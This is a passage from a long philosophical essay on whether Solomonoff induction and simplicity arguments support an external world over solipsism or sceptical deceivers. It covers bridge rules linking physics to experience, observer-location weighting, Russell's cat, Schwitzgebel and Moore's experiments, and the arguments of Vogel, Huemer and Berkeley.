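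Yudkowsky's main example is a photon sent towards a vast empty region of space. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, eventually nobody here could interact with the photon, even in principle. A theory in which the photon then disappears needs an additional law that makes an exception to the conservation of energy. The laws supported by ordinary experiments imply that the photon continues to exist. Yudkowsky calls this belief in the *implied* invisible, as opposed to the *additional* invisible, such as an undetectable monster that eats the photon. The moon that added 20 bits to a program without changing its output was an additional invisible. The distinction would matter to people deciding whether to send colonists too far away for any message to return, since they would need to know whether the colonists would go on existing.

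The argument applies better to equations than to programs. Suppose a program for the world of cells works backwards. To find a cell's value, it finds the values of the three cells that determined it at the previous step, then the cells that determined those, and so on back to the start. It computes only the triangle of cells that could have affected the record, and it needs no additional law to leave out the others. In the same way, the shortest program for our sense data might never compute the departed photon.

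Yudkowsky's argument can still work despite this, because he assigns the probability to the general equations and then infers the photon from them. As one commenter explained, Solomonoff induction supplies the laws, and someone then uses them to draw conclusions about photons. This second step assumes that the laws hold where the program has computed nothing. A realist would naturally assume this, but the length of the program doesn't justify it.

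### One's own place and one's own brain

Solipsists also have to explain two features of what people observe. First, the laws of physics hold in the same form away from the observer's own position, and a separate, fairly complicated specification picks out the place from which the observations come. This looks like a remarkable coincidence if the observer is all there is. Second, the things people observe include their own brains, each of which seems to contain a copy of its owner's mind. A solipsist would have no reason to expect the apparent world to contain such an object.

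These features can't rule out any program that prints the data. If a deterministic program prints everything someone has seen, including a scan of their brain, it gives the scan a probability of 1, whether or not it computes a world. Any coincidence must therefore make the program longer.

A program that contains only regularities among experiences is plausibly longer than one that computes a world and locates the observer in it. The first program needs one rule to link the sight of an emptied wine glass to blurred vision, another to link the sight of an anaesthetist's syringe to a gap in experience, and many more for illness, injury and sleep. A program that computes a world doesn't need these separate rules, because the brain at the observer's location follows the same chemical laws as the wine, and changes to that brain alter the output. Likewise, a program centred on the observer has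 to include the observer's movements in its account of everything in view, much as Ptolemy's model built the Earth's movement into the path of every planet.

This is a good argument against a solipsism that has no laws, or whose laws all refer to the observer, but not against one that uses the physicist's program.

### What could beat both a list and a world

The comparison between a list and a program that combines laws with a location rests on two claims, sometimes called the "world and claw" assumptions. The claw is the part that extracts an observer's data from the world. Both claims concern the parts of a universal machine, which reads its program from an input tape, computes on a work tape, and prints the result.

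The work-tape assumption is that the shortest programs for our sense data make the machine compute a world on its work tape and extract the observations from it. The input-tape assumption adds that the program itself has separate stretches of code for the world and for the claw, which extracts the observations. The work-tape assumption could be true without the input-tape assumption, because a single piece of code might do both.

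The world of cells shows how that could happen. Suppose the cells are numbered and the observer is at cell 30. The program already contains the number 30, because the law is number 30. Instead of using 10 bits for the locator, it could reuse the law's number as an address. If the instruction to do so took 4 bits, cell 30 would gain a factor of 64 over a cell with a full 10-bit address, for a reason unrelated to the cell itself. In a more thoroughly interleaved program, there might be no separate locator to measure. This casts doubt on sums such as Hutter's 111 bits, and on any attempt to calculate from them which observer one is likely to be, but the program would still contain the world.

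The work-tape assumption matters more for the external world, and showing that the world program is shorter than the list does not establish it. Suppose the law instead makes a cell become 1 when exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and the observer is one cell to the right of the starting 1. The record then has a 1 at steps 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255 and 511, and 0 at every other step up to 1,000. The world program is still much shorter than the list. But a program that prints a 1 whenever the step number is one less than a power of two (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) is probably shorter still on any ordinary machine, and it computes no cells. The Solomonoff prior then favours a program that leaves out the world, even though the world exists by stipulation in this example.

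Rule 30 has no obvious shortcut of this kind, so the strength of the argument depends on which of the two laws our situation resembles. Some parts of experience do have shortcuts. People can predict the tides at a harbour by adding regular cycles, without computing the movement of the ocean. A similar formula for a whole life, with its conversations, newspapers and weather, is much harder to imagine. But Solomonoff induction includes every computable way to compress a string, and people can imagine only a few of them.

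Two possible arguments for the work-tape assumption avoid comparing program lengths, but both rest on doubtful premises. The first is that Solomonoff induction must favour an external world because it is intuitively the simplest explanation of experience. But an intuitively simple explanation need not have a short program on a chosen machine, and many people are more certain that there is an external world than that it is the simplest explanation. The second argument assumes that we live in an external world, which is what a sceptic questions. It also assumes that Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, but the convergence theorems cover only predictions.

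Searching for the shortest program can't settle the matter either, because failing to find one shorter than physics would not show that none exists. The best available evidence is that physicists have compressed an enormous range of observations with a few equations, and nobody has matched them using rules that refer only to experiences. But that evidence comes from people who were looking for physical laws, and hardly anyone has looked as hard for alternatives.

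## The rule that links physics to experience

The equations of physics describe fields and particles, not anyone's observations, so a physical hypothesis needs a bridge rule to turn physical states into bits. In the world of cells the rule took almost no code, because the observer recorded the value of one cell, but it is much harder to extract observations from the physical state of a brain.

### From a tomato to two bits

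Suppose someone looks at a ripe tomato, and the encoding uses two bits for each point in the visual field: 00 for black, 01 for green, 10 for red and 11 for white. The laws in the program determine how light leaves the tomato, how it changes molecules in the retina, and which cells then fire in the visual cortex. The locator picks out this brain at this moment. By now the program has computed the states of an enormous number of atoms, but it hasn't printed anything. The bridge rule might then make it print 10 whenever one group of cells fires quickly and another fires slowly.

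Another program could have the same laws and locator, and compute the same tomato and brain, but print 01 under those conditions, which would predict that the person sees green. Physics alone therefore predicts neither colour. There are 24 ways to pair four colours with four codes, so choosing the right pairing takes fewer than five bits. Most of the rule's length comes from picking out the right cells and their firing rates in a description that mentions only atoms or fields.

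We represent the universe in terms of atoms or quantum fields, but experience in terms such as red and green. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) describes this mismatch as a "type error". We can't tell from experience alone what its physical basis is. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people discovered neurons only by opening skulls and using microscopes. A machine that examined its own transistors would have an easier task, since each would have a positive or negative voltage, but it would still have to work out which voltage represented a 1.

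Bensinger also shows that a bridge rule can change what someone believes about the world. An imaginary reasoner called Cai sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y). Its first four views are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY. Cai supposes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the patches show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit these views.

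| Hypothesis | Bridge rule | Law of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with further rules for when tiles turn black or white |
| B | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |

Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge rule and B has the simpler law. They make different predictions about the tiles that Cai can't see and about the colours it will see next.

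Bensinger warns against putting all the complexity in either the physical world or the bridge rules. If bridge rules can be as complicated as we like, the universe might be a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. If they have to be as simple as possible, we will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like our mental states. Solomonoff induction avoids the apricot because it counts the length of the whole program, which would have to contain a verbatim list of the experiences as well as a description of the apricot. A world of objects shaped like mental states is more of a threat, since it is close to idealism and needs hardly any bridge rule. Its disadvantage is that its laws have to describe the order of experiences directly.

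### Whether the rule costs bits

Some materialists think the rule should add nothing to a program's length. In their view, what a brain experiences follows necessarily from its physical state, so a program that specifies the physics already specifies the experience.

A program that computes a brain needs code to get from the firing of certain cells to the bits 10, even if those cells could not have fired without an experience of red. Temperature is a similar case. The temperature of a gas follows from the motion of its molecules without an extra law of nature, but a program that computes the molecules and prints the temperature still needs code to average their kinetic energies. Whether the link between brain and experience is necessary affects what the rule is, but not the code. For a materialist the rule translates between two descriptions of one event, while for a dualist, who thinks that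 mind and matter are both fundamental, it is an additional law of nature.

In his 2014 sequel, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger asks whether a reasoner that fully understood its own physical make-up could drop the rule. He doubts it, because perceptions and hypotheses serve different functions. Without the rule to link them, a reasoner would keep collecting data but never revise its beliefs. A reasoner that kept the rule could still accept that its perceptions were physical events, just as people use both biological and chemical descriptions of the same cell.

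The dualist's version of the rule has a further problem, which Schaffer (2020) raises in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*. Some dualists explain the correlation between brain states and experiences by proposing fundamental laws that connect them. Such a law would need a physical state on one side, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres in the case of pain. Schaffer argues that this state must be simple enough for a fundamental law but must also match what happens in people when they are in pain, and that these two conditions conflict. The firing of nerve fibres is too high-level to be simple, and replacing it with all the arrangements of particles that could make up such firing gives a vast, miscellaneous list. Schaffer compares the proposal to von Neumann's use of "measurement" in a basic law of quantum mechanics, which physicists now widely reject.

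The rule linking physics to experience is less objectionable when judged by program length. A program can define a nerve cell once in terms of molecules and then reuse the definition, which takes far fewer bits than listing every arrangement of molecules, though far more than F = ma. The materialist's program needs those bits too. Schaffer objects that a rule this complicated is a poor candidate for a fundamental law, but a materialist doesn't claim that it is one.

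The length of the rule gives idealists only a limited advantage. An idealist who relabels all the particles as ideas still has to specify which of those ideas make up the sight of a tomato. That takes the same rule, which adds the same number of bits to the physicalist's program and the idealist's. A program can avoid those bits only by working with experiences directly, without physics.

Leaving out the bridge rule may shorten a program considerably, but a verbatim list of sense data would still soon become longer than a physical explanation. Suppose the rule takes a million bits, in addition to Hutter's 160,000 for the laws of physics. If we ignore chance events, a list of visual data at a million bits a second becomes longer than this after 1.2 seconds. Even if the rule took ten gigabytes, the list would be longer after about 22 hours. The serious rival is a program that captures nearly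 all the order that physics captures, but states it as laws about experiences. A long bridge rule would make such a program more competitive.

### Consciousness and order

The blog post *solipsism is underrated* compares solipsism and materialism in Bayesian terms. Materialism has a low prior because it has to assume that matter somehow gives rise to experience, whereas solipsism takes experience as basic. Solipsism has a low likelihood, meaning that it gives a low probability to the orderly observations people have. The post claims that the two views are closer in probability than most people think, not that solipsism is more probable.

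One commenter replied that a hypothesis isn't improbable just because nobody has found a satisfying explanation. People who had never heard of electricity would be baffled that a laptop can prove theorems by moving electrons around. Another commenter answered that the longer people fail to explain consciousness, the less likely it becomes that they ever will. That is true, but the evidence is weak while so much about the brain remains unknown. The post's author also doubted the laptop comparison, because explaining how a system processes information may not explain why being that system feels like anything.

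Solomonoff induction weights hypotheses by the length of their programs, not by how puzzling they are. Any deterministic program that prints the data fits them perfectly, so solipsism gets no extra credit for explaining consciousness, except perhaps for the bits it saves by not needing a bridge rule. The mystery of consciousness counts against materialism only if it makes that rule longer, and a mysterious rule can be short. For example, specifying which of two voltages goes with a 1 takes a single bit, even if nobody can say why it is that one.

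Some materialists treat consciousness as an illusion, so they need to explain only why people believe they are conscious. One commenter on the post objected that the usual reason to believe physics is that it explains experience, including the experience of seeing the results of experiments. *Why physics should care about the mind* similarly argues that physicists' evidence ultimately comes from experience, though they usually state it as the positions of pointers or marks on a photographic plate. A physicalist who dismisses experience as evidence therefore needs some other reason to believe in physics.

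The commenter considered counting only instrument readings as evidence, but this still requires a rule that links the physics to the readings. Another commenter thought this rule would be much easier to find than one for felt experience. That seems right, since engineers write down the rule for a thermometer when they mark its scale. But a reading can't change anyone's mind until somebody sees it, so the account still has to include experience.

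The objection works against someone who denies that there are any observations, but not against a materialist who accepts the string of bits as data and denies only that anything non-physical lies behind it. This materialist position is consistent with Solomonoff induction, though a program that models the physical world still needs a bridge rule to print the string.

### A physical process or a computation

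In November 2025, Demski's *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* used the length of the bridge rule to compare two theories of consciousness. Computationalism holds that what an experience is like depends entirely on which computations a brain or other device carries out, so a perfect digital simulation of a brain would have the same experiences as the brain. The rival theory identifies experience with some fairly simple physical process, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. The argument comes from a talk by a blogger called cube_flipper, and Demski's reconstruction of it has five premises:

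- Solomonoff induction is a good standard for what to believe.
- To predict observations, we should use a model with a complete physics, a bridge rule that gives the experience at any region of space and time, and a pointer to our own region.
- Bridge rules based on computations are complex compared with those based on physical processes.
- Rules based on physical processes fit our experience at least as well.
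- Our theory of consciousness should be the same as our theory of the bridge rule.

It follows that we should prefer the physical-process theory. This conclusion is awkward for computationalists because many of them would accept most of the premises.

Demski has reservations about Solomonoff induction as a standard for reasoners with limited computing power, but finds it hard to deny that simpler theories deserve more weight. The three-part model also needs some defence, because the best compression might mix the parts together. Demski thinks that someone who analysed the code might still find them. Giving the bridge rule a location as its input requires the more substantial assumption that other places can contain experiences too.

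Demski mainly doubts the claim that computational rules are more complex. The argument for it is that computers have layers. To work out what a laptop is computing, a rule has to get from voltages to logic gates, from gates to machine code, and from machine code to a program in some higher-level language. Computationalists think that extra layers make no difference to experience, so their rule has to handle any number of them. Demski suspects that there is a short general definition of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation, in which case the layers would add little to the rule's length. But nobody has found one, and a correct definition might be one that no program can apply, which would make it infinitely long by Solomonoff's standard. Even a short definition might be longer than a rule that reads physical quantities directly, since the program has already computed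 the physics. Demski concedes that, without a specific proposal, rejecting the claim amounts to flat denial.

The definition is hard to find for the same reason the fraction program was hard to classify. If any dictionary is allowed, almost every physical system carries out almost every computation.

One commenter on Demski's post argued that the premise is false because a complete physical state contains more information than the computation in it. That doesn't follow, since a short instruction can read one number from a very detailed state. Another objection was that a physical rule would grow each time someone moved to a new kind of hardware, while a computational rule would stay the same. Demski was sympathetic, but noted that defenders of the physical theory expect the person's experience to change with the hardware.

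An experiment might not settle this. Surgeons of the far future could alter a brain's electromagnetic field while leaving its computations unchanged. Demski predicts that the person would notice no difference, while cube_flipper, as Demski understands it, expects the experience to change. The person would give the same reports either way, because the same computations produce them. A defender of the physical theory could therefore say that the experience had changed and the person was mistaken about it.

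The outcome depends on what the string of sense data includes. If it contains only what a person can notice and report, the bits stay the same after the operation, and a rule that derives them from the altered field gets them wrong. If it also contains differences the person can't notice, nobody could write the string down. One commenter noticed part of this problem, that a computationalist might leave out details of the field that the other side considers essential. The choice of encoding could therefore decide the argument before anyone compares description lengths.

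All of one person's data come from one brain, so the rule that outputs them doesn't need to work on laptops. The layers add length only to a rule general enough to cover every possible device, and Solomonoff induction gives more weight to a rule that works only on this brain if that rule is shorter.

### Whether the rule covers other people

The argument's final premise is that a rule each person has learned from their own case applies to everyone. Demski does not object to this, but describes it as an assumption against solipsism and against mixed views, such as a physical theory for oneself and computationalism for everyone else.

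The program's length does not show whether other people have experiences. The program applies its bridge rule at one location and prints the result, so it needs no exception for other brains. This leaves a gap in a natural defence, which is that a universe with only one conscious brain would be more complicated because its bridge rule would need an exception for all the others. Yudkowsky's argument about the departing photon has the same form and the same gap.

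The shortest rule might not even work on other people. Suppose a rule that stores the positions of one person's colour-sensitive cells takes 2,000 bits, while a rule that can find such cells in any human brain takes 3,000. The prior then favours the narrow rule by a factor of 2^1,000, even if everyone sees colours. However, cells die and connections shift over a lifetime, so a rule with stored positions would need constant corrections, while one that found the cells by their connections would keep working. A rule that works for one person at the ages of 5 and 80 would probably work for two people of the same age. This is a good reason to expect the shortest rule to work on other human brains, but a much weaker reason to expect it to work on an octopus or a digital simulation.

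Other people's reports don show whether the rule applies to them. When someone says "red", the laws of physics already account for the sound, so the program that predicts it doesn't have to attribute an experience to the speaker. My own data also leave open the old question of whether your red is the same as mine. They determine which pattern of firing goes with the bits 10 in me, but the same pattern might go with 01 in you. According to Demski, cube_flipper counts this against computationalism, since a physical theory can hold that a particular configuration of the electromagnetic field is red wherever it occurs. But the physical theory also needs the assumption that what is true in one's own case is true in others.

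The assumption is reasonable, since we treat other regions of space as obeying the laws we have found in our own, and other people's brains resemble ours in structure, origin and behaviour. But our reason for applying the rule to other people's brains is a general belief that nature is uniform, and the length of a program for one person's data can't justify that belief.

### Why this observer and not a quark

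If the rule also applies elsewhere, we can ask why our observations come from this place. A quark seems easier to specify than a person, because the laws already refer to quarks. A program could track a single quark and print its position as a string of bits, without any code for finding brains or reading nerve cells. So before seeing any data, someone using the Solomonoff prior would apparently expect observations more like a record of a quark's position than a human's experience.

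The quark program still doesn't compete with physics to explain human data. If it were 500 bits shorter than a program for a person, it would start with 2^500 times the weight, but it would be eliminated as soon as it printed a wrong bit. Observing that one isn't a quark also doesn't show that code for observers is short, because a long program can survive if no shorter one prints the data. However, the prior still makes it surprising to be an observer at all. Most other theories of how to reason about one's place in the world avoid this surprise by assuming that one is an observer, so they don't explain that fact either.

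A stranger result is that people with identical observations can get very different probabilities. Imagine a million copies of one person in identical white rooms, numbered from 1 to 1,000,000 on the outside of the doors. Someone in one of the rooms would ordinarily give each number a probability of one in a million. But suppose the shortest locator specifies the room by writing its number in binary, on a machine whose programs use three symbols instead of two, so that each extra symbol divides a program's weight by three. Room 1 takes one symbol and room 10 takes four (1010), so room 1 is 3^3, or 27, times as likely. Room 1,000,000 takes 20 symbols, so it is more than a billion times less likely than room 1. Dividing by the total weight of all the rooms gives room 1 a probability of about one third.

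One critic calls this effect "soul magnetism", as if people with shorter addresses attracted more souls. A bet shows how odd it is. If there are just two rooms, numbered 1 and 2 (1 and 10 in binary), the odds are three to one in favour of room 1. Each copy can take a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. The expected gain is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so both accept, and together they lose $40. Relabelling the rooms 0 and 1 would make the odds even without changing anything inside the rooms.

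This effect is useful when there are infinitely many rooms, because weights that shrink as the addresses get longer can add up to 1, while equal probabilities cannot. Such weights might also reduce the probability of being a brain that forms by chance in empty space and briefly has the same experiences as an ordinary person, if those brains have longer addresses.

Defenders of the method can fairly say that the shortest locator probably wouldn't use door numbers. Since nobody knows what it would use, a person in one of the rooms might reasonably treat all the rooms as about equally likely. But that guess would only reflect the person's ignorance of the prior's actual weights, which would still differ if some addresses were shorter. The occupants could never correct the difference from inside, because they all see the same white walls.

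The million programs share the same code for the world and the same bridge rule, so their unequal weights don't affect the case for an external world. The inequality does affect how seriously we should take the weights as probabilities, because the copies are equally real and equally conscious, and the extra weight on the one in room 1 reflects only how a particular machine writes numbers.

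## The philosophical argument from simplicity to external objects

Philosophers argued from simplicity to an external world long before anyone measured simplicity in bits. Bertrand Russell gave the most famous version of the argument in "The Existence of Matter", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He grants that all of life could logically be a dream, but he sees no reason to believe that it is, and he thinks that objects existing independently of us explain our experiences more simply.

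### Russell's cat

Suppose someone sees a cat in one corner of a room, looks away, and then sees it in another corner. If the cat exists when no one sees it, it walked across. If it is only a set of sense data, it stopped existing and then appeared in a new place. The cat also gets hungry between meals, and Russell finds it odd that its appetite should grow just as fast while it doesn't exist. He thinks human speech is even harder to explain without a mind behind it. He doesn't appeal to what other people report seeing, because their voices are themselves sense data.

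A program can track the unseen cat's hunger with a number that goes up by one every hour and returns to zero after a meal. When the number passes eight, the program prints a mewing cat. A solipsist can instead use a rule about experiences, which prints a mewing cat if more than eight hours have passed since the last sight of the cat eating. The two rules are about equally long, so hunger alone gives little support to the claim that the cat exists unseen.

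Suppose a neighbour feeds the cat while its owner is out. The owner might later notice a quiet cat, a dirty bowl, a lighter bag of food or a remark from the neighbour. A program that computes the meal needs one rule for each effect, while a program that links the experiences directly may need one for each pair, because the owner could notice any of them first. With 20 effects, that is 20 rules against 190. The solipsist could use equally few rules by adding a number that records whether the meal took place, but that number would stand for something the solipsist never experienced. Measured in bits, Russell's argument is strongest for unseen events with many effects, and his example of a hungry cat is too simple to show this.

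Schwitzgebel and Moore, in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* (2015), find it odd to call Russell's world simple, since it contains billions of people and far more objects. If simplicity means program length, Yudkowsky's point about distant galaxies answers this objection. They also object that cats and voices appear in dreams, with no real hunger or thought behind them. Russell replies that science can partly explain dreams if there is a physical world. Schwitzgebel and Moore point out that a solipsist could similarly explain the cat as an imperfect projection of the solipsist's own mind. Neither explanation is detailed enough to turn into a program, so nobody can compare their program lengths.

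### Three experiments against solipsism

Schwitzgebel and Moore therefore looked for cases in which solipsism makes a definite prediction. They tested the view that nothing exists except one's own stream of conscious experience, not even an unconscious part of one's mind. Schwitzgebel was the subject of all three experiments, which took place on one day. He allowed himself ordinary reasoning, knowledge of his current experiences, and memories from after the experiments began.

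Schwitzgebel looked for signs of something that could reason or remember better than his conscious self. A lack of control over experience would not have been enough evidence against solipsism. He willed himself to draw the queen of clubs from a deck and got the ten of diamonds, but a solipsist can accept that experiences don't obey the will.

In the first experiment, an Excel spreadsheet produced 20 numbers between 1,000 and 4,000, none of them divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Schwitzgebel took about two seconds to guess whether each was prime, let the spreadsheet label them, and then worked out the answers by hand. He repeated this with Roman numerals. He reasoned that if only his experiences existed, the spreadsheet's labels should be no more accurate than his guesses.

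SelfAwarePatterns' *proof that the external world exists* (2014) quotes a similar test from Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. The narrator asks a satellite for figures to five decimal places, hides the printed reply without looking at it, and spends an hour or more calculating the same figures himself. He reasons that the two sets could not match if he were deranged and had imagined the satellite's reply.

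The second experiment tested memory. Moore read out 20 three-digit numbers twice, and Schwitzgebel recalled as many as he could. They did the same with 20 groups of three letters, after a two-minute delay. Moore then showed him the full lists and explained that the numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012, and the letter groups from every other letter of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that the lists followed these rules. He estimated about a one-in-a-million chance that some other simple rule would have produced the items he remembered, so he concluded that the forgotten items had also stayed the same.

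In the third experiment, he played 20 games of speed chess against Moore, with about five seconds for each move.

| Test | Schwitzgebel | The apparent computer or collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, ordinary numerals | 11 of 20 correct | 19 of 20 correct |
| Primes, Roman numerals | 13 of 20 correct | 19 of 20 correct |
| Three-digit numbers | Recalled 7 of 20 | All 20 fitted the rule |
| Three-letter groups | Recalled 8 of 20 | All 20 fitted the rule |
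| Speed chess | 2 wins | 17 wins, with 1 stalemate |

Schwitzgebel later traced the spreadsheet's two apparent mistakes to his own errors in checking.

A solipsist can answer that laws connect experiences directly, and that one of them makes the word "prime" appear beside prime numbers. Schwitzgebel and Moore find such a law implausible because it would have to depend on what a numeral means. The numbers 1867 and 3023 are both prime, but their numerals look no more alike than those for 1867 and 1387, which is not prime. For the memory test, the solipsist needs a law that lets a forgotten list affect experience after a gap in time, or one that lets a later experience cause an earlier one. For the chess games, the solipsist might appeal to dreaming. Schwitzgebel and Moore reply that chess moves in dreams are vague or unrealistic, and that if a dreamer's unconscious mind chose brilliant moves,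 something would exist outside the stream of experience.

These laws look less strange as programs. A program can test whether a number below 4,000 is prime by trying to divide it by the whole numbers from 2 to 63. It can start with the number and print the picture from it, so it doesn't have to recognise the numeral in the picture. It can also repeat a list the person has forgotten, since twenty three-digit numbers take about 200 bits to store and can be printed twice from one copy. But such a program divides numbers and stores lists without printing these steps. If the unprinted steps correspond to anything real, solipsism in Schwitzgebel and Moore's sense is false, so a solipsist has to treat the program as only a tool for prediction.

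The prime-number results also provide less evidence than they might seem to. If a solipsist expects each label to be right only half the time, 40 correct labels have a probability of 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion, which amounts to 40 bits of evidence. A test for primes probably takes more than 40 bits of code, so the labels would not justify adding one to a program, whether the program attributes the test to a computer or to a law of experience. A lifetime with reliable calculators would provide many times the evidence needed, but Schwitzgebel had set aside everything he remembered from before that day.

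Schwitzgebel and Moore's conclusion is limited, since it allows the external world to be material, divine, an evil demon or an unconscious part of the self, provided that it can host intelligence. In his later book *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel argues that it is reasonable not to dismiss entirely the possibility that only one's own mind exists. Even if the experiments refute solipsism, they don't rule out a deceiver who is good at arithmetic and chess.

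### A deceiver who copies the world

In *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Vogel (1990) argues that such a deceiver is a worse explanation than real objects. Schwitzgebel and Moore quote his main example, that "the fact that something is spherical explains why it behaves like a sphere". If something that isn't a sphere behaves like one, we need a longer explanation. If a demon or computer is imitating a ball, the explanation needs extra principles for why the imitation rolls, looks round from every side and feels round in the hand. Vogel adds the premise that better explanations deserve more belief, and concludes that we should prefer the explanation that the ball is real.

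However, a program for the physical world represents a ball only as a centre and a radius, and it needs code to work out how a round thing rolls and looks. The deceiver's program needs the same code, so the principles that supposedly come with a real ball add bits to both programs.

Likewise, a deceiver may not need an extra rule to keep two solid objects out of the same place. A program that stores the world as a grid with room for one object in each square already prevents overlap, while one that stores a list of objects with their coordinates has to check for collisions. The need for an extra rule therefore depends on how the program stores positions, not on whether the objects are real.

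Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, defends a version of Vogel's argument based on vision. He holds that a world of spatial objects explains the spatial content of visual experience systematically, and better than the usual sceptical hypotheses do. A wire cube illustrates how a spatial model could save bits. If each coordinate takes 10 bits, a drawing of the cube's eight corners takes 160 bits. A three-dimensional model takes 240 bits, and each view then needs only 60 more for the observer's position and the direction and tilt of the gaze. If the code for perspective takes 1,000 bits, the model is shorter from the 13th view onwards. This is a good reason to use a three-dimensional model instead of a list of drawings. But a computer that deceives us with a virtual cube can use the same model, so the saving doesn't favour a real cube over a virtual one.

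Chalmers reports in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* that Vogel himself described a deception that copies the structure of the world, in which parts of a computer disk stand in the same pattern of causal relations as real objects. The number of bits such a deceiver adds to the program depends on how much of the deceiver's own world the program computes. If it computes none of that world, the deceiver adds no bits, because "the computer did it" is only another label for the same program. If it also computes a larger world with a computer in it, the extra code wraps around the program for physics. Only 50 bits of extra code would make the odds about 10^15 to 1 against the deceiver. Vogel's conclusion then holds, but because the program computes an additional world, not because imitation balls need more geometry than real ones.

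The calculation changes if one universe contains many simulations. Chalmers's *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) takes this possibility seriously because, as Nick Bostrom has suggested, technology may one day allow beings to simulate perhaps vast numbers of whole worlds. The laws of the outer universe would then also cover the simulated people, and the extra bits needed to specify one of them would mostly give that person's location. Suppose each simulated copy of a person had an address 20 bits longer than the original's. One copy would have about a millionth of the original's weight, but a million copies would together have about as much as the original. Whether simplicity counts against simulations therefore depends on how many there are and how easy they are to locate.

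### Vague deceivers and detailed ones

In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) uses probability instead of simplicity to argue against the hypothesis that he is a brain in a vat that scientists are stimulating with a computer. If the hypothesis doesn't specify what experiences the brain will have, it gives a very low probability to the orderly ones we do have. If it does specify them, its prior probability is very low. Huemer credits a brief, early defence of this approach to Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985).

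To support the first half, Huemer had a computer generate 200 images by colouring a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at random, and all of them looked like static. He argues that if every sequence of experiences is equally likely, a brain in a vat would almost certainly experience something just as meaningless. Huemer relies on intuition for what counts as an orderly experience, but we can measure order by program length. Few strings compress by even 20 bits, and our experiences seem to compress by far more.

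The second half of the argument is that adding details to the hypothesis only moves the improbability from the data to the hypothesis. The probability that scientists stimulate a brain and give it orderly experiences is the probability that they stimulate a brain, multiplied by the probability that its experiences are orderly if they do. Suppose a vague hypothesis takes 100 bits to state, and the data take another 1,000 bits to encode under it. Writing the data into the hypothesis adds 1,000 bits to it and leaves nothing more to encode, so the total is 1,100 bits either way.

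A sceptic can reply that the real-world hypothesis is vague too. Someone who perceives reliably might have lived on Mars or been an octopus, and a real world without stable laws would look like static. Huemer accepts this and lets the real-world hypothesis include lasting objects that obey laws. He points out that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis needs these too, since it includes a brain, a vat and a computer. But even if the scientists' world has laws, nothing makes the brain's experiences orderly, because those experiences don't correspond to the objects around it.

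Huemer's argument also depends on the prior probability of the real-world hypothesis, a point he connects with an objection Vogel made to BonJour. A low probability for the deceiver hypothesis doesn't help if the real-world hypothesis had an even lower prior. Huemer says he has very little idea what that prior is, but he sees no reason to give the vat hypothesis a much higher one, since the two are about equally simple and general. He therefore still needs a claim about their relative simplicity, though a much weaker one than Russell or Vogel needs.

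The argument from static assumes that all sequences of experiences are equally likely. If the scientists instead connected the brain to a universal machine and tossed a coin for each bit of its program, the brain's experiences would have exactly the probabilities that the Solomonoff prior assigns. Orderly experiences would then be far more likely than if the scientists tossed coins for the pixels.

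Huemer's own view of indifference seems to support choosing the program by coin tosses. He asks how likely a 100-mile journey is to take less than an hour and a half, given that it takes between one and two hours. Treating all durations as equally likely gives 1/2, while treating all speeds from 50 to 100 miles an hour as equally likely gives 2/3. He prefers 2/3 because the speed explains the duration. A program likewise explains its output, so indifference should apply to programs. If so, the vague deceiver predicts orderly experiences about as well as a randomly chosen law-governed world does, and the main remaining objection to it is the wrapper.

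Huemer's second argument, which he thinks applies indifference correctly, concerns the scientists' purposes, equipment and skill. They might want to produce pleasure, art, comedy or just the sensation of purple, and few of their possible aims would lead them to simulate an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century. Their equipment would also have to run without noticeable delays, and their enormous program without noticeable bugs. This argument is more convincing than the one from static, but it works best against deceivers who resemble human programmers, because a demon's deception might have no bugs and nobody knows what a demon would want.

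### Berkeley's single cause

George Berkeley held that God produces our experiences directly, without any matter. This view seems simple because it replaces countless material objects with one cause. Chalmers calls it "at least a cousin of the evil-demon hypothesis", although Berkeley thought that our ordinary beliefs were true and that nobody was deceiving us.

Huemer's treatment of divine explanations suggests a reply to Berkeley. Huemer imagines a philosopher who rejects Newton's theory of gravity because God might choose to move the planets according to Kepler's laws, which describe their orbits. He objects that this God could equally have chosen any other paths, or followed Kepler's laws until a certain day and then stopped. The divine explanation would fit almost any motion, so it gives a very low probability to the motions astronomers observe.

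Someone could make the theory more specific by saying that God always follows Kepler's laws. The program would then predict the planets well, but it would need separate rules for falling apples, whereas Newton's theory covers apples and planets with one law. If God always follows Newton's laws instead, the program needs no separate rules for apples. It contains the physicist's laws plus whatever it uses to describe God. If describing God adds nothing to the program, Berkeley and the physicist have the same program under two descriptions, and its length doesn't depend on how many causes each of them names.

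### Why simplicity should count

Even if a physical world gives the shortest program, a sceptic can ask why short programs should be more likely to be true. Hasan assumes that inference to the best explanation is justified, meaning roughly that the hypothesis that better explains all the evidence is more probable. *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism* refers readers to James Beebe's *The Abductivist Reply to Skepticism* (2009), which discusses attempts to justify that kind of inference. Methods are usually justified by their past success, but that doesn't help here. Past success at predicting experience is evidence that the method predicts experience, and a deceiver's world would contain the same successes.

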